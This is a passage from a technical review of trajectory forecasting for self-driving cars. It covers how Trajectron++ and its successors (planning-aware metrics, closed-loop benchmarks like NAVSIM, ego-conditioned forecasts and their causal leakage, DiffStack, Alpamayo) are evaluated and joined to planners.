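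Farid and colleagues tested the monitor with Trajectron++ in 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a driving dataset with its own simulator, and labelled harmful failures by hand. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful failure above a random harmless case. Their monitor scored 0.946, compared with 0.693 for a detector that flagged only unlikely movements. Two existing tests that also used the planning cost scored 0.932 and 0.912, so most of the gain came from using that cost.

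At its best setting, the monitor missed 7.9% of harmful failures and raised false alarms in 8.4% of the other cases. Only 3.5% of cases were harmful, so about seven in ten alarms would have been false. That is probably too many for emergency braking but could be acceptable for choosing recordings to study.

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, found a weakness in comparing the actual cost with forecast costs. When they applied this method to 96 simulated scenarios, it flagged every one as a failure. They suspect that the simulated drivers behaved so differently from the training data that all the forecast costs were wrong. Their own measure, regret, compares what the car did with the best it could have done given what the other agents actually did. It covers both false alarms and false reassurance, because either can lead the car to make a worse choice.

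They also retrained a forecaster, AgentFormer, on the 20 scenarios with the highest regret. In three held-out high-regret scenarios, its collision cost fell from 10.8 to 3.8, compared with 7.2 after retraining on 20 random scenarios. This is direct evidence that errors that affect the plan are the most useful to fix, although three scenarios is a small sample. Lower forecast error was associated with better driving in the high-regret scenarios but not in the low-regret ones.

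### Does accuracy predict good driving?

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, compared eight forecasters in a simulator where other road users react to the self-driving car. They used two planners and scored driving on safety, speed and comfort. They trained the forecasters on data from the same simulator, so a mismatch between real and simulated traffic could not explain the results. Driving quality had no significant link with accuracy on recorded data, but a strong link with accuracy measured while each forecaster was in use.

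They attribute the difference to a "dynamics gap". Suppose a forecaster wrongly expects an approaching car to yield. The ego vehicle pulls out, and the other driver has to brake. A recording contains only the other driver's response to what the human-driven car did, so it cannot show this braking. Planning-aware metrics computed on recordings have the same limitation, however well they weight the errors.

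Tran and colleagues also estimated how much each factor improved the correlation between forecast accuracy and driving performance. Counting only agents that might affect the plan improved it by 0.17 with one planner and 0.20 with the other. Closing the dynamics gap improved it by 0.77 and 1.16. Changes above one are possible because correlations run from −1 to 1. They cite Ivanovic and Pavone for the idea that similar errors can affect driving differently, but selecting relevant agents is much cruder than gradient weighting, so this is not a direct test of the 2021 metric. The estimates are also uncertain because the study covered only eight forecasters. Measuring accuracy while the planner is using the forecasts requires a closed-loop test, which already yields a driving score.

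The forecaster's speed also affected the driving. When the simulator ran in real time, the constant-velocity forecaster, which takes about a millisecond to compute, led to the best driving, and forecasters that took about a quarter of a second led to the worst. The test did not include Trajectron++, but its developers reported times of around one second per scene on a laptop, which would have been a serious handicap.

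Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, used real maps and traffic from nuPlan. They selected 50 scenes, such as merges and pedestrian crossings, in which the ego vehicle had to interact with other road users, and paired each forecaster with two planners. One planner uses only the most likely path for each agent, while the other prepares contingency plans for several possible paths. The table shows the average driving score, from 0 to 1.

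| Forecaster | Single-path planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|
| Simple motion rules | 0.697 | 0.748 |
| AutoBot | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Wayformer | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| True future | 0.746 | 0.881 |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and was slightly less accurate on recorded data, but it scored 0.032 higher with the contingency planner and the same with the single-path planner. This is weak evidence that the smaller model is better. Each scene is 2% of the test, and a collision sets its score to zero, so two scenes could account for the difference. MTR-Mini had fewer collisions than MTR with the contingency planner (one versus four) but more with the single-path planner (eight versus six).

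The effect of the planner is clearer. Simple motion rules beat AutoBot by 0.112 with the single-path planner but lost to it by 0.042 with the contingency planner. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that AutoBot's forecasts changed too much from moment to moment for a planner that follows only the most likely path. The reversal is a problem for Ivanovic and Pavone's condition that a metric should not depend on the planner, because no single ranking can be right for both planners if the better forecaster differs between them. A planner-independent metric could still help find harmful errors, but a company choosing a forecaster would need to test the candidates with its own planner.

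The other agents in these scenes followed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did. The test was closed-loop for the ego vehicle, but it left out the reactions that Tran and colleagues consider most important.

Da, Isele and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tried to build a score that tracks driving quality more closely. In simple scenes, such as steady motorway traffic, their score mainly rewards accuracy. In critical ones, such as busy intersections, it mainly rewards diversity, meaning a wide spread of forecast paths. A neural network estimates the probability P that a scene is critical, and the score is

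P × diversity − (1 − P) × ADE

Across 9,059 nuScenes scenes, the score's correlation with driving quality was between 0.18 and 0.27, depending on the forecaster, so it accounts for at most 7% of the variation. ADE had a stronger correlation, but in the wrong direction, as scenes with larger errors tended to have better driving. This may be because traffic moves faster on open roads, which increases both forecast errors and the score for efficient driving. Da and colleagues calculated these correlations across scenes for one forecaster at a time, so the correlations do not show whether the better of two forecasters would get the better score.

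None of these three studies tested Trajectron++. Da and colleagues used a constant-velocity model, AutoBot, MTR and Wayformer. The studies therefore don't show how well Trajectron++ would do with a modern planner in closed-loop driving.

### Scoring the drive instead of the forecast

Ivanovic and Pavone later co-authored *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that scores the car's plan by its consequences. A driving system receives real sensor data and commits to a path for four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that path while the other agents follow their recorded paths. The score is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise it is mainly a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, with weights of 5, 5 and 2. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and gets full marks for the rest scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12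 ≈ 0.92.

The benchmark also removes easy scenes. In the full dataset, keeping a constant speed and heading scored 79%, while human drivers scored 91%. In the harder scenes that remained, the scores were 22% and 95%. An average over all recorded traffic can therefore hide large differences in the scenes where driving requires judgement.

NAVSIM's scores matched closed-loop results better than displacement errors did, but the car cannot revise its plan and other road users do not react to it. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes the first version as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics. The second version, introduced in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), adds a second stage with synthetic sensor data that depends on where the first plan led. Its scores correlated strongly with closed-loop scores.

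*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports no correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving scores across seven driving systems. NAVSIM's original score did correlate with closed-loop driving, but it misranked some systems because they balanced safety and progress differently. The NAVSIM score also rates the driving system as a whole, so a low score does not show whether the forecasts or the planning were at fault. This was one of Ivanovic and Pavone's objections to PKL.

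## From forecasting module to driving system

Forecasts shape the ego vehicle's plan, but the plan also affects what other road users do. When a car starts to merge, the driver behind may slow down to let it in. A planner that treats the forecasts as fixed can't take advantage of this, and in dense traffic it may wait for a gap that never opens. Pavone's group therefore designed Trajectron++ to produce ego-conditioned forecasts, which estimate how others would move if the ego vehicle followed a particular plan.

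### Forecasts that depend on the car's plan

The planner proposes several paths, such as merging now or waiting two seconds. For each path, the model forecasts how the other agents would move, and the planner uses those forecasts to score and compare the paths. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021), a paper from Waymo, phrases the question as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

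Trajectron++ uses a bidirectional LSTM to read the candidate plan forwards and backwards and condense it into a short vector. This vector becomes part of x, so the plan can change the probabilities of the 25 kinds of behaviour. The decoder also receives the plan one time step at a time as it generates the forecast.

When Salzmann and Ivanovic gave the model the ego vehicle's recorded path, distance error fell but negative log-likelihood (NLL) got slightly worse, rising from −4.26 to −3.90 at one second and from −1.76 to −1.75 at three seconds. The recorded path made the most likely predicted paths more accurate but did not improve the full distributions.

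Every candidate plan needs its own forecast. At 1.2 seconds per scene, the slowest time on the 2020 laptop, forecasting for ten plans one after another would take 12 seconds. A car's computer could be much faster by processing the plans in parallel and reusing calculations that don't depend on the plan, such as the summaries of past movement.

### Why a recorded merge can mislead the planner

The model learns from drivers who chose when to merge, and most drivers merge when the car behind is already making room. Suppose that in 100 recorded encounters, the car behind slows early in 40. The driver ahead merges in 36 of those 40 encounters, but in only 4 of the remaining 60. The car behind slowed early in 90% of the merges, so a model given the plan "merge" will forecast early slowing with a probability of 0.9. But if a self-driving car merged in all 100 encounters, the car behind would slow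 early in only 40, because the early slowing happens before the merge and is not a response to it.

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, showed the danger in a small simulation. A human-driven car travelling at 8 m/s and a robot car travelling at 5 m/s were each 15 m from the point where their paths crossed. The robot car would normally give way, but it planned to accelerate hard and go first. A forecast that treated this plan as an observed fact predicted that the human driver would yield every time. When the researchers made the robot car carry out the plan in repeated simulations, the human driver sometimes didn't yield, and the cars could collide. Drivers who did yield braked much later than predicted.

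Tang and colleagues then tested Trajectron++ itself on nuScenes. They split the ego vehicle's recorded six-second path into three two-second segments and measured how much each one helped the model forecast the first two seconds. The second and third segments accounted for about 40% of the path's total contribution to reducing final displacement error, though they should have contributed nothing, because other drivers cannot react to something that has not happened yet. This amounted to only about 2 cm on average, but they expect the bias to matter mainly in the small share of scenes with close interaction.

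The leak came from the vector that summarises the whole plan. When they stopped this vector from influencing the choice among the 25 kinds of behaviour, the later segments no longer had any effect on average. The decoder still received the plan step by step, and the distance errors hardly changed. But the NLL, where lower is better, was 1.77 without the leak and 1.61 with it, so a benchmark based on NLL would rank the leaking version higher even though it is less safe for planning.

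*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), from Waymo, reports the same pattern in a different forecaster, which builds forecasts from a vocabulary of 169 small movements, choosing one for each agent every half second. Giving the model another agent's path step by step improved its main accuracy score by 3.7%, while revealing the whole path in advance improved it by 8.2%. The paper attributes most of the larger gain to forecasts that make no sense as reactions. In recorded traffic, for example, a car stopped behind another usually moves off after the car in front does. If the ego vehicle plans to drive forward, a model given the whole plan may therefore forecast that the car in front will move, and a planner that relied on this forecast would drive the ego vehicle into that car.

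Step-by-step input removes much of the problem. In the merging example, the model would forecast early slowing with a probability of 0.4 until the merge began, because it would have no information about the merge before then. But if a driver merges because the other driver waved, and the recording doesn't include the wave, the data would still make it look as though the merge caused the other car to yield. Seff and colleagues acknowledge that recordings alone cannot rule out such hidden causes, and *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes a similar point more generally about models that forecast the results of actions.

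Pavone's group adopted a version of the step-by-step rule in *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023). Chen, Karkus and colleagues require "causal consistency", meaning that if two candidate plans are identical for the first two seconds, the forecasts for those two seconds must be identical too. They warn that encoding a whole plan at once can break this rule. Trajectron++ encodes plans this way, though they do not mention it in the warning. They also note that the true response to a plan nobody carried out is unknown, which makes these models hard to train.

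Their planner uses the forecasts to decide when to commit to a maneuver. Suppose a car in the next lane will stay there with probability 0.8 and cut in with probability 0.2. Overtaking carries no penalty if the car stays but a penalty of 100 if it cuts in, for an average of 20. Staying behind carries a penalty of 10. The planner could instead edge forward for a second, at a penalty of 1, and then overtake if the other car has stayed in its lane or brake if it has not. If braking adds a penalty of 12, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.4. The planner works backwards through a tree of such choices to find the policy with the lowest average penalty. In closed-loop simulation, it did much better than planners that committed to a single path. However, the simulated drivers came from a model learned from data, so the test cannot show how real drivers would respond to unusual plans.

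### Joining the forecaster to the planner

The group had started using Trajectron++ inside a planner soon after publishing it. *Leveraging Neural Network Gradients within Trajectory Optimization for Proactive Human-Robot Interactions* (Schaefer, Leung and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that has to cross a crowd without getting in people's way. The method forecasts each pedestrian's path twice, once as if the robot were absent and once given its plan, and penalises plans that make the undisturbed path unlikely. Because Trajectron++ is differentiable, an optimiser can calculate how a small change in the robot's movement would change the forecasts, and adjust the plan to reduce the penalty.

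A separate safety rule limits the robot's movement when it is close to a position from which a pedestrian could force a collision within one second. In tests with ten simulated pedestrians, the robot stayed about 1 m from the nearest person, whereas three other planning methods came within about 0.1 m, which counts as a collision. The tests used ten random starting arrangements for each crowd size. Running Trajectron++ took most of the computing time, and Schaefer and colleagues thought the robot could make two or three plans per second with six or fewer people, but only with better hardware and software.

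An optimiser can make forecasting errors more dangerous, because it searches for plans with favourable forecasts and may find one that looks good only because the forecast is wrong. The optimiser in this study penalises plans that depend on people changing course, which reduces the risk somewhat.

Another problem is that Trajectron++ outputs a separate distribution for each agent. Two cars may each have a likely path through the same junction but be unable to take those paths at the same time. If a planner considers every combination of modes, the number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with three modes each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

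*ScePT* (Chen, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2022) addressed both problems by forecasting small groups of agents together. At each time step, the model predicts each agent's next movement based on where the others in its group are. For an ego-conditioned forecast, it fixes the ego vehicle's path and predicts how the other agents respond at each step. Its forecasts for different agents collided less often than those of Trajectron++, and almost never when training included a penalty for collisions. Joint forecasting also reduced the rate of overlapping forecasts in Waymo's MotionLM from 4.0% to 2.9%.

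ScePT was less accurate for individual vehicles. Its average FDE on nuScenes was 1.63 m at three seconds, compared with 1.14 m for Trajectron++. At one second, the FDEs were 0.44 m and 0.07 m, although the Trajectron++ figure may be too low if the coding error also affected nuScenes.

The collision penalty also mattered for unusual plans. When the researchers made two cars in a forecast brake hard, the model had one car behind them brake and another change lanes. A version trained without the penalty had both cars hit the vehicles in front. The sensible reactions therefore depended on the added penalty, since ordinary traffic recordings contain few examples of such behaviour. The researchers also connected ScePT to a contingency planner, which prepares a path for each joint forecast but requires all the paths to start with the same action. With three joint forecasts, forecasting took less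 than 240 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and planning took less than 60. The researchers demonstrated the combined system but did not compare driving quality.

### Training the forecaster through the planner

Ivanovic and Pavone argued in 2021 that forecasting errors matter according to their effect on the plan. *DiffStack* (Karkus, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to training. In its chain of three modules, Trajectron++ makes the forecasts, a planner chooses among sampled paths and a controller refines the chosen one. The planner and controller minimise a cost with terms for collisions, progress towards the goal, position and heading in the lane, and control effort. Trajectron++ runs here without a map or ego-conditioning.

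After each training example, the system calculates the plan's cost given where the other agents actually went. It then works backwards through the controller and planner to find how a different forecast would have lowered that cost, and adjusts Trajectron++ accordingly. Choosing the lowest-cost path is normally an abrupt decision that gives no useful gradient, so during training the planner assigns each path n a probability proportional to exp(−βCₙ), which changes smoothly with the forecast. Here Cₙ is the path's cost, and a larger β favours low-cost paths more strongly. With β = 1, two paths with costs of 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

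The table shows results on nuScenes. The plan costs are in hundredths, relative to a planner that ignores the nearest vehicle, and lower is better.

| Forecaster for the nearest vehicle | ADE (m) | Plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| Trajectron++, standard training | 1.32 | −1.61 |
| Trajectron++, errors weighted by planning sensitivity | 1.43 | −1.77 |
| Trajectron++, trained through DiffStack | 1.27 | −1.86 |
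| True future | – | −2.25 |

DiffStack improved on standard training by 15.5% and closed 39% of the gap to a planner that knew the true future. Weighting errors by planning sensitivity, as Ivanovic and Pavone had proposed, also produced better plans than standard training, even though the forecasts were slightly less accurate on average. This supports their view that accuracy alone is a poor guide, but DiffStack's method of training through the planner worked better than their weights. The experiment was simpler than real driving, because the system forecast only the vehicle nearest the ego vehicle and used the true futures of all the others.

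Training only for good plans, without a term for forecast accuracy, gave almost the same plan cost (−1.87), but the negative log-likelihood (NLL) rose from 0.42 with standard training to 8.01. The plan cost did not depend on the spread of the forecasts, so training did not reward accurate estimates of the spread. Such a forecaster could perform badly with a planner that uses the spread to set safety margins.

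In another test, Karkus and colleagues shifted all the training targets for the forecasts by one metre to imitate a mismatch between modules. With standard training, the plans became worse than those made without forecasts. Training through DiffStack largely corrected the error and brought the plan cost back to −1.61.

The DiffStack paper also reports ten-second closed-loop simulations in which other agents followed their recorded paths. Standard training led to slightly worse driving than having no forecasts, with a cost of 0.87, compared with −4.37 for DiffStack. DiffStack's improvement came mostly from better lane keeping, because the standard forecaster often predicted unlikely intrusions that made the car swerve unnecessarily. The collision cost was almost the same for both (−8.21 and −8.20). Since the other agents could not react, the simulations did not test whether DiffStack handles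 interaction well.

*MIND-Stack* (2025) later extended this kind of training to the full chain from sensors to driving commands, including the module that estimates the vehicle's own position. The system ran on a real vehicle platform.

### Use in research and industry

Other researchers have used the released Trajectron++ code. DisDis and DiffStack both build on it, and Tang and colleagues at Berkeley used it to study the causal problem. DiffStack's own code has a smaller following. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, listed 104 stars and 8 forks (copies that others can modify) for it around August 2025. These counts measure interest among programmers, and a company could use the code without appearing in them.

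Evidence that the ideas spread to companies is harder to interpret. Waymo's MotionLM paper cites Trajectron++ as earlier work on step-by-step forecasting, but MotionLM has no latent variable and uses a different training method. Uber had also published a forecaster that used vehicle equations before Trajectron++ appeared. The influence is clearest at NVIDIA, where Pavone leads autonomous vehicle research and Ivanovic also works. ScePT, DiffStack and the tree planner all came from there, so this is largely the same people continuing their own work.

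No public document appears to show that any production car uses Trajectron++ in its driving stack. Ford supported the original research through an alliance with Stanford, and a Ford employee co-authored the paper, but this doesn't establish that Ford used the model in its vehicles, nor does Pavone's position at NVIDIA establish that NVIDIA deployed it. NVIDIA researchers built DiffStack around Trajectron++ but tested it only on recorded data and in simulation. Companies don't usually publish details of their production software, so undisclosed use remains possible.

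### From a separate forecaster to Alpamayo

Pavone and Ivanovic work on NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which replace the chain of modules with a single model that turns camera images into a path for the ego vehicle. Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, also writes a short explanation of its driving decision. It uses the unicycle equations from Trajectron++, but applies them to the ego vehicle instead of other road users. In closed-loop simulation, it had fewer close encounters with other road users than a version that output only a path.

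A model of this kind must still account for where other road users will go, but it need not output a forecast for each of them. Without those forecasts, engineers cannot measure forecast accuracy or calculate planning sensitivity, and the 2022 monitor for harmful forecast failures would have nothing to check. The written explanation may mention that a pedestrian could step into the road, but that is much less precise than a probability distribution over the pedestrian's positions. A developer could run a separate forecaster to check the main model's path, but this would require more computation.

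Pavone and his co-authors wrote in the DiffStack paper that fully end-to-end systems lack the interpretability engineers need for debugging, verification and safety guarantees, and that it was unclear how well such systems would handle rare but critical situations. They designed DiffStack to gain the benefits of joint training while keeping forecasts that engineers could inspect.
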